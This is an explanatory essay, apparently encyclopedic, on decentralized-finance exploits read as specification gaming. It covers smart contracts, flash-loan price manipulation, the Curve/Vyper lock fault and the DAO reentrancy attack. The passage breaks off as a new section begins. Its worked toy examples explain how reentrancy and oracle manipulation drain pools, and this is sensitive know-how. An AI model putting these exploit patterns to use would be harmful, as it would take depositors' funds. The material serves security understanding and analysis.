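# Decentralized-finance exploits as specification gaming: what code permits and what its developers meant

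## Smart contracts and decentralized finance

A smart contract is a program, stored on a blockchain, that holds assets and moves them according to its own rules. Decentralized finance (DeFi) consists of lending, trading and other financial services that smart contracts run without a bank or broker. DeFi contracts held $83.95 billion on 30 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *DeFi TVL Hits Lowest Since Aug. 21* (2026). Many of the losses in DeFi have come from exploits, which are sequences of transactions that the code permits but that take value in ways the developers did not intend. AI researchers call a similar problem specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended result.

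### Blockchains and validators

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers maintain together. New transactions arrive in batches called blocks, each of which follows on from the one before. *All smart contracts are ambiguous* (Grimmelmann, 2019) explains why such a ledger is hard to falsify. A transaction counts only if the payer has signed it with a private key, a secret number that nobody else should have, and if it is consistent with the ledger's history, so nobody can spend a coin they never received. Every participant may hold a full copy of the ledger, and no copy is the official one. Tampering with the record therefore requires corrupting a large share of the participants, whereas at a bank it might be enough to corrupt one clerk.

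The copies must match. On Ethereum, a blockchain built to run programs as well as record payments, computers called validators keep them matching by checking transactions and agreeing on the chain's history (older chains call these computers miners). A validator's operator deposits at least 32 ether, Ethereum's own currency, according to ethereum.org's page *Block proposal*. The network can destroy some or all of this deposit if the validator cheats, for instance by voting for two contradictory histories.

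*Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, another page on the same site, follows a transaction from start to finish. The user signs and sends it, and the computers that receive it check the signature and the sender's balance. In each twelve-second slot, the protocol randomly picks one validator to propose a block of waiting transactions. The other validators rerun those transactions to check the result, and a randomly chosen committee votes on the block. Every 32 slots there is a checkpoint. Once validators with two-thirds of all the deposited ether have voted for a pair of checkpoints, the history up to the earlier one is final. To reverse it, an attacker would have to lose at least a third of all the deposited ether.

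Validators check the signature, the balance, and the result of running the code, but not what a transaction is for or whether the contract's developers would approve of it.

### How a contract runs

*Introduction to smart contracts*, a page for developers on ethereum.org, describes a smart contract as a collection of code (its functions) and data (its state). Like a user's account, a contract has an address on the blockchain and a balance, but no user controls it. A developer deploys a contract by sending a transaction that contains the compiled code. Anyone can then use it by sending a transaction to its address that names a function and supplies the inputs, along with money if the function takes payment. A function can call functions in other contracts, so a single transaction may run several programs that different developers wrote independently.

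The code runs on the Ethereum Virtual Machine, a simulated computer that each participant runs separately. The page *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM)* writes its behavior as a function:

Y(S, T) = S′

S is the old state, which includes every account's balance and every contract's stored data. T is a set of new transactions, and S′ is the resulting state. The function is deterministic, so the same S and T give the same S′ on every machine. Validators need this property to reach agreement by recomputing one another's work. Each elementary instruction uses "gas", which the sender pays for in ether. Putting a number on the machine's short-term stack uses 3 gas, while writing one to a new place in permanent storage uses 22,100.

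A transaction either completes or has no effect on the state, except that the sender pays for gas either way. evm.codes' *About the EVM* explains that if an instruction cannot run, or if a condition the programmer wrote into the code is false, execution reverts and the machine undoes everything the transaction changed. The failed transaction can still appear in a block. Alchemy's *revert transactions* mentions that a contract that calls another can catch a failure in the inner call and continue, so part of a transaction can fail without reverting the rest. A programmer can still easily make the whole transaction revert when something goes wrong. For example, someone planning a chain of ten trades can end it with the condition "revert unless I now hold more than I started with", and lose only the fee if the plan fails.

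Once a contract is on the chain, nobody can edit its code. *Upgradeability Is a Bug* (2019), by the security auditors at Consensys Diligence, explains that this rule lets strangers accept an offer written as a smart contract without trusting the person who made it, because they can read the code and know that this exact code will run. But the rule also prevents a developer from editing the code to fix a mistake found the day after launch.

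Developers can work around the immutability of deployed code by using a proxy. Users send their calls to a first contract, which holds the data and the money and forwards each call to a second contract, which holds the logic. Neither contract's code changes, but whoever controls the proxy can replace the address it forwards to, so that different code runs from then on. Users must therefore trust whoever has that control. *Upgrading smart contracts*, also from ethereum.org, suggests a mandatory delay before any upgrade takes effect, so that users who dislike the change can leave, but notes that this also delays urgent repairs.

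Upgrades of this kind seem to be rare. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) classified 44 million contracts and found that about 3% were upgradeable proxies. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) found that only 583 of 32,186 proxies on Ethereum (1.81%) had ever switched to new logic. Both counts give an abandoned experiment the same weight as a lending service with billions in it, so they are a poor guide to how much of the money in DeFi is held by code that somebody can replace.

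The rules of the virtual machine that runs a contract can also change while the contract's code stays the same. In November 2026 Ethereum's developers reached rough consensus to keep in their next upgrade a steep increase in the gas cost of creating new stored data. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that they did so despite earlier concerns about the effect on existing contracts. The upgrade did not yet have a date for the main network.

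### The vending machine and the self-enforcing agreement

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, coined the term "smart contract" in the 1990s, before any blockchain existed. He meant a set of promises in digital form, together with the procedures by which the parties carry them out. In *Smart Contracts*, Szabo (1996) proposed the vending machine as an ancestor. It takes in coins and gives out a product and the right change, and anyone with coins can use it. Its lockbox only has to be secure enough that breaking in costs more than the till contains.

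Elsewhere in the same article, Szabo distinguished two ways of securing an agreement. A court is "reactive" because a judge decides what happens to the offender only after one party breaks a promise and the other complains. A mechanism such as a combination lock on a room of trade secrets is "proactive" because it makes breach expensive in the first place. The vending machine works like the lock, since a customer who has not paid does not get the snack. In this sense, an agreement is self-enforcing when the mechanism that records it also carries it out, without a court or other party. Szabo claimed only that such mechanisms could make breach expensive, "sometimes prohibitively so", and he thought that good design could reduce the need for courts without removing it.

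Grimmelmann lists the ways a real vending machine falls well short of the ideal. It can sell only snacks. The buyer cannot see its program, which might be a swindle. The technician who has the key to the coinbox could be bribed, and anyone can smash the glass. A blockchain improves on each point. It runs any program, shows the code to everyone, and spreads control across many validators. Its assets exist only as entries in the ledger, so there is no physical container to break into.

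The developers' page on ethereum.org implements the vending machine as a contract of about twenty lines that sells cupcakes. Its purchase function checks that the buyer has sent at least 1 ether per cupcake and that enough cupcakes are left. If either check fails, the transaction reverts. If both pass, the contract lowers its own stock and credits the buyer. The contract enforces the sale itself, and neither side can back out halfway.

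The first check requires a payment of "at least" 1 ether per cupcake, and no later line gives change, so a buyer who sends 5 ether for one cupcake loses the other 4. The contract also has no function that lets the owner withdraw money, so every payment stays in it permanently. The page is a teaching example, and its writers no doubt left out change and withdrawals to keep it short, but the contract would still run exactly as written if someone deployed it.

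### The parts of decentralized finance

Most DeFi services copy older financial services, with changes made because the other party may be anonymous and legal action would take too long. Four components matter for most exploits.

A *lending pool* is a contract into which people deposit assets for others to borrow. It cannot check a borrower's income or seize their other property, so it requires collateral, usually worth much more than the loan. A borrower might lock up $200 of one asset to borrow $150 of another. If the price of the collateral falls too far, the contract lets anyone repay part of the debt in exchange for collateral at a discount, which gives them a reason to do so. This is called a liquidation, and it is meant to recover the depositors' money while the collateral still covers the debt. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) reported that lending protocols held more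 than half of the value then in DeFi on Ethereum.

An *automated market maker* is a contract that trades one asset for another at a price set by a formula. A conventional exchange matches people who want to buy with people who want to sell. The market maker holds a stock of both assets and deals with whoever turns up. *Automated Market Makers for Decentralized Finance (DeFi)* (2020) analyzes several formulas for the purpose, among them the constant-product rule:

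x · y = k

Here x and y are the amounts of the two assets in the pool, and a trade must leave their product k as it was. (Real pools also charge a small fee, which the figures below ignore.)

Suppose a pool holds 100 tokens and 10,000 digital dollars, so that k is 1,000,000. For a very small trade, the price is y/x, or $100 a token. Now a trader pays in $2,500. The pool then holds $12,500 and must hold 80 tokens to keep the product at 1,000,000, so the trader receives 20. The trader has paid an average of $125 a token, and the next buyer faces a price of 12,500/80, or $156.25. The larger the trade relative to the pool, the further the price moves. If the token still sells for $100 elsewhere, other people will sell tokens to the pool until its price comes down, but they need their own transactions to do so and can't interfere while the first one is still running.

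A *price oracle* is the source from which a contract reads an asset's price. The lending pool needs one to value its collateral. It cannot look the price up on a website, because validators fetching the number separately might get different answers and fail to agree on the new state. One solution is a third party that reports outside prices to the chain. *A First Look into DeFi Oracles* (2020) examined this arrangement at four early DeFi platforms. Another is to read the price from an automated market maker, which is already on the chain. This needs no reporter, but it lets anyone with enough money move the price by trading. The second version of Uniswap, a well-known market maker, lets contracts use a price averaged over time, which reduces the effect of a sudden jump but lags behind the market.

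Lack of money used to be an obstacle for attackers. A *flash loan*, which is taken and repaid within one transaction, removes most of that obstacle. If the borrower has not repaid the money by the end, the lender's contract reverts the transaction, undoing the loan and everything the borrower did with it. The lender therefore runs no risk of default and requires no collateral. Flash loans have ordinary uses, and liquidators rely on them heavily. They also let an attacker use large sums that he does not own, as *Empirical Review of Smart Contract and DeFi Security* (2023) points out.

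a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, from the research arm of an investment firm, describes how the pieces combine in a price-manipulation exploit. The pool above is enough to show it, with invented figures and no fees. An attacker takes a flash loan of $10,000 and spends it all on tokens. The market maker now holds $20,000 and 50 tokens, so its price has gone from $100 to $400. The attacker takes his 50 tokens to a lending pool that reads its prices from this market maker and lends up to 75% of the value of the collateral. It values the tokens at $20,000 and lends him $15,000. He repays the flash loan and keeps $5,000. He never comes back for the tokens, which are worth $5,000 at the price everywhere else, and the depositors in the lending pool are short by $10,000. (The other $5,000 goes to whoever sells tokens to the market maker afterwards and brings its price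 back down.)

Every step of the attack was a valid transaction. The attacker signed with his own key, the market maker kept the product of its reserves constant, the lending pool lent the fraction its code specified, the attacker repaid the flash loan on time, and the validators re-executed everything and got the same result. The depositors will say that he robbed them, and nearly everyone else will agree. Wall (2016), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, described the same difficulty in the DAO exploit, which drained $53 million from an investment fund made of smart contracts. The investors felt that someone had stolen their money, yet the transfers did not violate the contract. If the code is the entire agreement, it is hard to say what the attacker did wrong. Calling it theft implies that the parties also agreed to something the code leaves out, which someone then has to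 specify.

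## What the code permits

A smart contract's literal semantics are what the program does on every possible input, regardless of what anyone intended. The attacker in the lending-pool example relied only on these semantics. Writing them down as a set makes it easier to compare what a contract permits with what its developers meant.

### The set of permitted sequences

Let t stand for a single transaction and S₀ for the state of the blockchain at the start. The function Y, from the formula for Ethereum's virtual machine, turns one state into the next. (In that formula T meant a batch of new transactions. From here on it means the following set.)

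T = all finite sequences t₁, t₂, …, tₙ in which each tᵢ is valid in state Sᵢ₋₁, where Sᵢ = Y(Sᵢ₋₁, tᵢ)

A transaction is valid if its sender has signed it, has not already used its serial number, and can pay for it. For a given contract, the sequences in T that matter are those that call it, directly or through other contracts. Since Y is deterministic, each sequence leads to one final state, so T covers everything that can happen to the contract's money.

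For the cupcake contract, T includes purchases in which the buyer overpays and purchases that revert because the buyer sent too little. It includes no sequence in which the owner withdraws the takings. Many members of T must be signed by particular people. For example, a transaction that empties Alice's account is in T, but only someone with Alice's key can send it.

Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, break Y down into smaller functions, from one that handles a whole transaction to one that performs a single instruction. Each always finishes, because gas eventually runs out, so running a given sequence shows what it does. Running every sequence is infeasible, because even a single call to a function that takes one 256-bit number has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs. Developers can therefore publish a program whose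 every behavior is computable and still not know what is in T.

The code permits any sequence that no check excludes, so a sequence can belong to T without anyone having approved it. Some designers of legal software prefer the opposite default. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a case study in which an AI system may use a taser only if a rule explicitly allows it. A smart contract can imitate this by accepting only listed callers or actions, but the list is also code, and T then contains any sequence that gets past it.

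### Four things called "the code"

People use "the code" to mean the source text programmers write, the bytecode a compiler produces from it, the rules of the virtual machine, or the software validators run. These usually agree, so the ambiguity rarely causes confusion.

How source code behaves depends on the compiler used. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou give an example from Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts. Before version 0.8, arithmetic wrapped around silently, so subtracting 1 from 0 gave the largest number that fits in 256 bits. From version 0.8 on, the same subtraction reverts. Suppose a token contract subtracts a payment from the payer's balance without first checking that the balance is large enough. If an empty account made a payment, it would end up with an enormous balance under the older compiler, while the payment would fail under the newer one.

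Bytecode is the list of elementary instructions that a developer deploys. It is limited to 24 kilobytes, and hardly anyone can read it comfortably. No compiler for the Ethereum Virtual Machine has an end-to-end proof that it preserves the meaning of the source code, and Solidity's optimizing compiler has a public record of mistranslations.

The Yellow Paper sets out the virtual machine's rules. *Formal and Executable Semantics of the Ethereum Virtual Machine in Dafny* (2023) describes it as hard to read and not a formal semantics, so the teams that write validators' software cannot easily guarantee that they interpret it alike. *FEther* (2018) likewise reports that the Yellow Paper did not always make the machine's behavior clear, and mentions a C++ client that helped fill the gap in practice. Several groups have since written the rules out mathematically. In *A Semantic Framework for the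 Security Analysis of Ethereum smart contracts* (2018), Grishchenko, Maffei and Schneidewind produced what they called the first complete step-by-step semantics of the bytecode, checked it against Ethereum's official test suite, and found mistakes in earlier attempts.

Validators run client programs that implement the Yellow Paper. If every client deviated from the paper in the same way, their shared behavior would determine which transactions went through. Strictly speaking, T therefore depends on both the bytecode and the software that executes it. The source code is not part of T's definition, although it is the only version that most developers, auditors and users have read.

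### The Vyper compiler fault

Curve is a DeFi exchange made up of automated market makers. People deposit assets in a pool and receive pool tokens, which are claims on a share of its contents. On 30 July 2023 attackers drained several Curve pools. Blockworks' *Curve suffers $70M exploit, but damage contained* put the total taken at over $70 million. The developers had written these pools in a language called Vyper and had protected them against reentrancy, which is calling a contract again before an earlier call has finished updating its records.

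An example with invented figures shows the danger. A pool holds 100 ether and has issued 100 pool tokens, of which the attacker owns 50. When he withdraws his share, the pool sends him 50 ether before it cancels his tokens. Sending ether to a contract runs that contract's code, so if he withdraws through his own contract, he can act before the tokens are cancelled. He deposits the 50 ether again. The pool now holds 50 ether but still records 100 tokens, so the deposit counts as doubling the pool and he receives 100 new tokens. The withdrawal then resumes and cancels his old 50, leaving him with 100 of the 150 tokens. They entitle him to two-thirds of the pool's 100 ether, almost 17 ether more than he started with. In the first of the real attacks, the attacker deposited 40,000 ether twice, receiving about 32,400 pool tokens for the first deposit and about 82,200 for the second, which was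 made during a withdrawal.

A reentrancy lock is meant to prevent reentrant calls. It is a stored value that a function sets when it starts and clears when it ends. If the value is already set, the function reverts. A Vyper programmer adds a lock by writing `@nonreentrant("lock")` above a function. Functions that use the same name are supposed to share one lock, so that nobody can make a deposit during a withdrawal. The Curve pools' source code used the same lock name for both deposit and withdrawal functions.

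OtterSec's *Vyper hack timeline* (2023) recounts that some researchers first mistook the attacks for a better-known kind of reentrancy. The security firm worked backwards from the bytecode and found that the deposit function checked storage slot 0 while the withdrawal function checked slot 2. Each function had its own lock, so a withdrawal left deposits unlocked.

The Vyper team's report traces the fault to a fix for an earlier bug. One release of the compiler sometimes put a lock in the same storage slot as other data, which in one contract was the management fee. The next release, in July 2021, corrected this but lost the line that checked whether a lock of that name already had a slot. The team had no test in which two functions shared a lock, so nobody noticed. Four months later, a programmer removed most of the fault while tidying up unused storage, and described it as "not a semantic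 bug but an optimization bug". The team added the missing test but did not realize that contracts already in use were at risk, so it did not warn the projects that had deployed them. Those contracts kept their faulty locks for another twenty months.

By about 15:00 UTC on the day of the attacks, OtterSec had worked out that another pool was vulnerable. Nobody could edit the pool's code, so any rescue had to use transactions the code already permitted. The researchers began writing their own exploit to get the money out before an attacker could, but someone drained the pool that evening.

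By the definition above, T includes the attacks. Let T-source be the set that would have resulted if the compiler had given the two functions one lock. T-source excludes the attacks. *CVE-2023-39363*, the fault's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, records that the compiler allocated the locks "incorrectly", a judgment that makes sense only if T-source is the standard.

A depositor who had read the source and understood it correctly would have been wrong about the contract, because the bytecode behaved differently. It is debatable which version bound the depositors. The case for the bytecode is that it was the only version on the blockchain, it was public and the same for everyone, and a sufficiently careful depositor could have decompiled it. But holding depositors to the bytecode undermines one of the main reasons for trusting smart contracts, which is that strangers can read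 the terms before accepting them.

English law would probably favor the source code. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended in *Smart legal contracts Advice to Government* (2021) asking what a coded term would mean to a "reasonable coder", someone who knows the programming language. It expected the terms to be in the source code in most cases, but advised parties to state this explicitly. If the parties instead put their terms in machine code that no human can read, the terms would mean whatever the code did when it ran. The Supreme Court had recently decided that a tax return written in English means the same thing even if a computer reads it first, but its ruling did not cover documents in computer language. The Law Commission accepted that a machine may interpret such a document differently from a person, and chose the person's reading because it is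 better evidence of what the parties agreed.

By that test, the attackers' withdrawals did not follow the terms. But the advice applies only where code is part of a legal contract, and it is far from clear that an anonymous attacker has made a contract with a pool's depositors.

### Grimmelmann's argument

Choosing the source over the bytecode does not quite settle the matter, because somebody still has to say what the source means. In 2023 Vyper had no finished language specification. Designing one was among the plans at the end of the team's report. Programmers knew what a shared lock should do from the way earlier compilers had treated it, and because giving two locks the same name serves no other purpose. Grimmelmann had argued four years earlier that the meaning of every program ultimately rests on agreement of this kind. His argument has three premises:

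1. A program's text does not determine its own meaning. The expression 3/2 gives 1 in version 2.7.15 of the language Python and 1.5 in version 3.7.1. The characters are identical, so the difference must come from outside them.

2. Whatever supplies the meaning is also a human product, and it has authority because people treat it as having authority. It may be a manual, a mathematical model, or a program that everyone uses as the reference. Python's inventor chose `**` as the sign for powers. Had he made it the sign for multiplication, 2`**`3 would be 6 and not 8. Nor do such references settle every case. The standard version of Python evaluates zero to the power of zero as 1 for whole numbers and reports an error for decimals.

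3. The agreement has to continue. Some programs that worked in Python 3.6 fail in Python 3.7, and everyone who uses the language decides whether to move to the new version.

He concludes that a program's meaning is a technical fact only relative to a language, and that what the language is depends on social facts. If people stop agreeing on the language, the program loses its meaning.

The second premise applies even in small matters. Yul is an intermediate language between Solidity and bytecode. *A Formalization of the Yul Language and Some Verified Yul Code Transformations* (2025) reports that the official documentation contained two grammars for Yul, and that the Yul team at the Ethereum Foundation told the researchers the newer one had replaced the older.

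A mathematical proof about a contract's code holds whether or not anyone agrees with it. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou built a system for proving that a contract's bytecode behaves like a readable model of the contract, whichever compiler produced it. The proof has to show that for any call, from any starting state, the bytecode either runs out of gas or gives the same result as the model. AI agents wrote the proofs, and a program called Lean checked them. The agents succeeded for 35 contracts, including a Curve lending vault written in Vyper, and the nine largest took between 6 and 35 hours each. In two cases, writing the model revealed an already known compiler bug. If someone had tried to prove that the pools exploited in 2023 matched a model in which the two functions shared a lock, the proof should have failed and exposed the fault.

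Such a proof can close the gap between source and bytecode. But it assumes a mathematical description of the virtual machine, and no proof can establish that validators will keep running the machine it describes. Grimmelmann makes the same point about program verification in general, arguing that a proof of correctness no longer applies if the semantics of the language change.

He then describes how agreement has failed on real blockchains, starting with data feeds. A contract that releases payment when a car arrives cannot detect the delivery itself, so it relies on an oracle to report it. Grimmelmann compares this with a well-known American case in which a buyer and a seller disagreed about whether "chicken" meant a young bird fit for frying or any chicken at all. The court found evidence on both sides, and the buyer lost because he had the burden of proof. A smart contract would treat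 the oracle's report that chicken had arrived as conclusive. Price feeds are ambiguous in the same way, since "the price" could be that of the last trade or an average over the past hour, on one exchange or on several. Morris, in *Hart contracts, not smart contracts*, describes a prediction market on which party would control the US House of Representatives. The Democrats had won the election but not yet taken their seats, and the two sides settled the meaning of "control" by placing larger and larger bets.

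These examples support a weaker claim than the one in Grimmelmann's title. The code determines how the contract responds to each possible report from the oracle. T includes both the sequence in which the oracle reports delivery and the one in which it does not. The dispute is about which report the oracle should have made.

Upgrades affect T itself. In 2017 Bitcoin's users adopted a change called SegWit, which moved some transaction data to a different part of each block to make room for more transactions. Enough miners announced their support, and on the agreed date they began rejecting transactions that broke the new rules. This changed T without altering any existing transaction or program. The Law Commission imagines a contract that pays Alice 10 ether a week from Bob's account until an unforeseen upgrade to the programming language cuts one payment to 5. Alice claims the other 5, and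 Bob replies that he owed only what the program transferred. Alice could argue her case under the reasonable-coder test, but not if the code simply meant whatever it did.

Sometimes a community splits over an upgrade. After SegWit, part of the Bitcoin community wanted to raise the maximum block size from 1 megabyte to 8, and the chain forked into Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash over the disagreement. Bitcoin Cash later raised its limit to 32 megabytes. A 32-megabyte block is valid on Bitcoin Cash but not on Bitcoin, so anyone describing what the code permits has to specify the chain. The DAO's legal terms referred to code at a certain address on "the Ethereum blockchain", but after the 2016 fork two chains fitted that description.

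### How much ambiguity is left

The best reply to Grimmelmann accepts all three premises but denies that much follows from them. All meaning rests on convention, including that of the numeral 8, and nobody calls arithmetic ambiguous for that reason. A text is ambiguous in the ordinary sense when competent readers find two plausible interpretations of it. For almost any deployed contract, on almost any day, they find only one interpretation of what the bytecode will do. Validators constantly recompute each other's results, so they would soon discover a disagreement about the rules, and a validator who departs from the majority loses money. Someone about to use a smart contract can also test the transaction on a copy of the chain first, whereas the buyer and seller of the chickens discovered their disagreement only after the birds had arrived.

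Grimmelmann concedes much of this. He writes that a program's meaning, relative to a given implementation, is "far more definite" than that of a typical term in prose, and that having to write code can force people to work out what they want. But he adds that code and prose fail in different ways. The meanings of ordinary words drift slowly, and nobody can redefine them for everyone at once, whereas a blockchain's users can redefine its code that way. The code's meaning therefore stays fixed for long periods and then may change suddenly.

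The reply is strongest where a contract deals only with things that exist on the chain. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) explains why by pointing to hardware, whose makers physically fix what the elementary operations do. If everything a rule mentions can be traced back to such operations, what falls under the rule is settled. This is possible for a balance in ether but not for a physical object such as a chicken. The paper calls this starting point "privileged (but also illusive)".

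People can agree on what code does and still fail to foresee an exploit. For about two years, every validator computed the same results for the Curve pools, and no one disputed what any instruction did. Yet depositors did not know that the code permitted a sequence of calls that would empty the pools. Code has an advantage over prose in that people can predict the result of an input they have thought of, but an exploit usually begins with an input that the developers did not think of.

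### Two senses of "code is law"

The slogan "code is law" comes from the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who meant something different by it than many blockchain enthusiasts do. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig (2000) observed that software and hardware regulate behavior online as effectively as statutes do. The internet's basic protocols move data without recording who sent it or what it contains, which hinders both censorship and efforts to catch people who distribute illegal material. He stressed that programmers choose how code regulates and can change it, and that the public should judge their choices by constitutional values, as it judges legislation, rather than defer to the code. When a music program was found to be secretly reporting the contents of users' hard drives to its maker, he thought the law should step in.

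The later claim is that code should be final. After the DAO exploit, some people argued on this ground that the attacker had done nothing wrong. In *Not-So-Smart Blockchain Contracts and Artificial Responsibility* (2018), the legal scholar Adam Kolber calls them purists. He takes no position on whether anyone should have reversed the losses, but he replies that their claim cannot settle the question because the code did not contain the parties' whole agreement. He also worries that the purists' view encourages people to hand over control to programs that nobody can easily overrule.

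Lessig's claim holds up well for smart contracts. Validators will execute a transaction in T whatever a court may think of it, and the law can usually act only afterwards. Even a fork, which can undo a transaction, works by changing the rules that validators run.

The claim that code should be final is harder to defend, as the Vyper case shows. Supporters of that claim have to choose between the source and the bytecode, and they can't settle the choice from the code alone. People could agree to treat the bytecode as final, and The DAO's terms came close by stating that no other document could add obligations "beyond those set forth in The DAO's code". But that statement was in English, in a document outside the code, and any contractual authority the code had came from people accepting those terms.

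## What the developers intended, and what makes an outcome a bug

Two days after the DAO exploit, Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, wrote in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (2016) that all theft and loss in smart contracts comes down to "differences between implementation and intent". This definition rules out the purists' view. If implementation and intent were identical, a supposed theft would be a donation, and money stuck in a contract would be money that somebody had chosen to burn.

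Emin Gün Sirer, then a computer scientist at Cornell University, had already questioned whether anyone could hold The DAO to such a standard. In Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack*, written when the attacker had taken just over 2 million ether, he argued that nobody can call something a hack or a bug without a specification of the intended behavior. The DAO had no specification apart from its code, which had few comments explaining its developers' thinking. The DAO was "its own fine print", and the attacker had read it better than the developers had. Sirer was sure that the developers would have readily kept the attacker's money if he had lost it by mistake, so he thought the only consistent response to the attacker's success was to congratulate him.

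Buterin compares the code with what people intended, while Sirer requires a written specification. A contract can match the intention but not the specification, or the reverse, so it helps to distinguish the two.

### Specification and intent as sets

The set T contains every sequence of transactions that the code permits. People usually care about the result as well as the sequence, since a withdrawal that goes through and pays nothing is no use to anyone. Call a sequence together with its result an outcome. Each valid sequence has exactly one outcome, so T can equally be read as a set of outcomes. Two more sets can then stand beside it:

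S = all outcomes that the specification allows

I = all outcomes that the people whose intent counts meant the contract to allow

(In the formula for T, S with a subscript stood for a state of the blockchain. S alone means this set.) I covers more than what people hope for. The developers of a lending pool would prefer that no borrower ever defaulted, but they intend the contract to allow defaults.

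In a faultless contract the three sets would coincide. The table shows the main ways in which they can differ.

| | In T? | In S? | In I? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | yes | yes | yes | A depositor withdraws her own money once |
| Implementation error | yes | no | usually not | A deposit during a withdrawal in the Curve pools, if the shared lock is part of the specification |
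| Specification error | yes | yes | no | A loan at a price that the borrower has just manipulated |
| Blocked outcome | no | either | yes | The owners of a frozen wallet withdraw their ether |

An exploit is an outcome in T and outside I that takes value, and it can result from either kind of error. Developers fix an implementation error by changing the code until it matches the specification. That repair doesn't work for a specification error, which remains even when the translation into bytecode is perfect. If the readable model of a contract contained the fault, a proof of the kind that Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou's agents wrote would succeed, and the exploit would still work.

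Auditors classify many of these exploits as business logic vulnerabilities. OWASP's *SC02:2026 Business Logic Vulnerabilities* (2026), from a nonprofit that catalogs software weaknesses, covers contracts whose code "does what it says" but still permits an exploit. One of its cases is the loss of $9 million from Yearn Finance, a DeFi investment service, in November 2025. A Yearn pool calculated its balances by repeated approximation. The attackers added and withdrew assets in such lopsided amounts that the approximation broke down, and the pool issued about 2.35 × 10⁵⁶ unbacked pool tokens. OWASP calls this a design flaw, which is right if the approximation method was the specification. If the specification was the formula that the method was supposed to solve, the code failed to implement it. Whether an error is a design flaw or an implementation error therefore depends on how detailed the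 specification is.

The best-known blocked outcome dates from November 2017. Parity, a software company, had written wallets that required several people's signatures before paying out, and hundreds of these wallets relied on one shared contract, called a library, for their logic. The library had a function that made its first caller the owner. According to Proskauer's *When smart contracts are outsmarted*, a user known as devops199 was the first to call it, then used his powers as owner to delete the library. The deletion froze 513,774 ether in 587 wallets, according to a Parity report quoted by Sophos. Someone on GitHub had pointed out the weakness in August and recommended that Parity call the function itself, but Parity treated the recommendation as an enhancement and put it off until a regular update. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2017) thought only a fork could bring the library back.

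Devops199's calls were in T and outside I, but he gained nothing from them, so they do not meet the definition of an exploit. The damage was that withdrawals in I were no longer in T. Buterin's phrase "theft or loss" covers both cases. A year earlier, he had proposed a remedy for loss, in which a contract not meant to be permanent could have an expiry date, after which a trusted owner may do anything on its behalf.

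Blocked outcomes can be hard to see even in a few lines of code. OWASP's page includes a short contract meant to illustrate careless lending. Its borrowing function calculates 75% of the requested amount and requires that figure to be at least the requested amount. No positive number satisfies this, so the contract would refuse every loan.

### How the DAO exploit worked

The attacker used reentrancy, and a toy version with invented figures shows the order of events. A vault holds 100 ether that belongs to other people, and the attacker deposits 10 more. When someone withdraws, the vault does three things:

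1. It looks up the caller's balance.
2. It sends the caller that amount.
3. It sets the caller's balance to zero.

The attacker withdraws through his own contract, which calls the withdrawal function again whenever it receives ether. Step 3 has not happened yet, so his balance is still 10 and the second call sends another 10 ether. Eleven payments take all 110 ether, though he deposited only 10. His contract then stops calling, and the eleven unfinished withdrawals resume, each setting his balance to zero. Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*, compares the fault to a cash machine that checks the balance, hands over the notes, and only then deducts them from the account. If the vault noted the amount, cleared the balance and then paid, there would be nothing left for the second call to withdraw.

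Whether the vault has an implementation error or a specification error depends on its specification, which the developers may never have written down. The rule "Pay the caller her recorded balance" allows all eleven payments, because the recorded balance was 10 each time, but most people who wrote that rule would have meant "Nobody may take out more than she put in," which allows only the first payment.

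The DAO was more complicated than the vault. It was an investment fund without managers that began selling tokens for ether on 30 April 2016 and raised about 11.5 million ether, then worth some $150 million. Token holders were to vote on which projects to fund, after curators had screened out malicious proposals. Mark, Zamfir and Sirer (2016), in *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"*, describe how a dissatisfied holder could leave. The holder could not withdraw ether directly, but had to propose a "split", wait at least seven days, and call a function named splitDAO, which moved the holder's share into a new fund, called a child DAO. After another 27 days, the holder could pay the ether out through the child DAO's own voting procedure.

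Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, traced the fault to the order of steps in the function splitDAO. The function calculated a holder's share from the number of tokens the holder owned and moved that much ether to the child DAO. It then paid the holder any reward that the fund owed, and only afterward set the holder's tokens to zero. If the holder was a contract, the reward payment ran that contract's code, and the attacker's code called splitDAO again. Because the attacker's tokens were still on record, the function moved the same amount of ether each time.

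The attack began on 17 June 2016 and moved about 3.6 million ether, a third of what the fund had raised, according to Brave New Coin's *SEC looks into token sales; ICOs subject to US security laws*. Estimates of its dollar value range from Wall's $53 million to more than $60 million, partly because the price of ether fell from over $21 to about $13 within a day. The ether went into a child DAO that the attacker controlled, but the 27-day wait applied to him too, as the Ethereum Foundation's *Critical update re DAO vulnerability* (2016) pointed out. This gave Ethereum's users time to agree on the fork that returned the ether. Four days after the first attack, a second attack took another 269,000 ether and was the work of a suspected copycat, according to BloombergQuint's *A trip down the crypto rabbit hole in search of the DAO hacker*.

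The DAO had no specification, but its code contains fairly strong evidence that its developers meant each holder to collect a share only once, which would make the repeated withdrawals a bug. The code calculates each holder's share in proportion to their tokens, which would be pointless if a holder could collect it repeatedly. It sets the tokens to zero at the end, and the obvious reason is to prevent a second claim. Daian also reports that the developers had already fixed the same programming pattern in a planned update. Even the post in which Sirer doubts that this was a hack describes the fault as allowing several withdrawals "when only one should be allowed", and later calls the attacker a thief.

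### Attacks that followed The DAO's rules

Sirer's challenge is harder to answer for some other attacks on The DAO that he and two colleagues had described three weeks before the exploit. These attacks used the fund's voting and splitting rules exactly as the developers had designed them, and needed no reentrancy.

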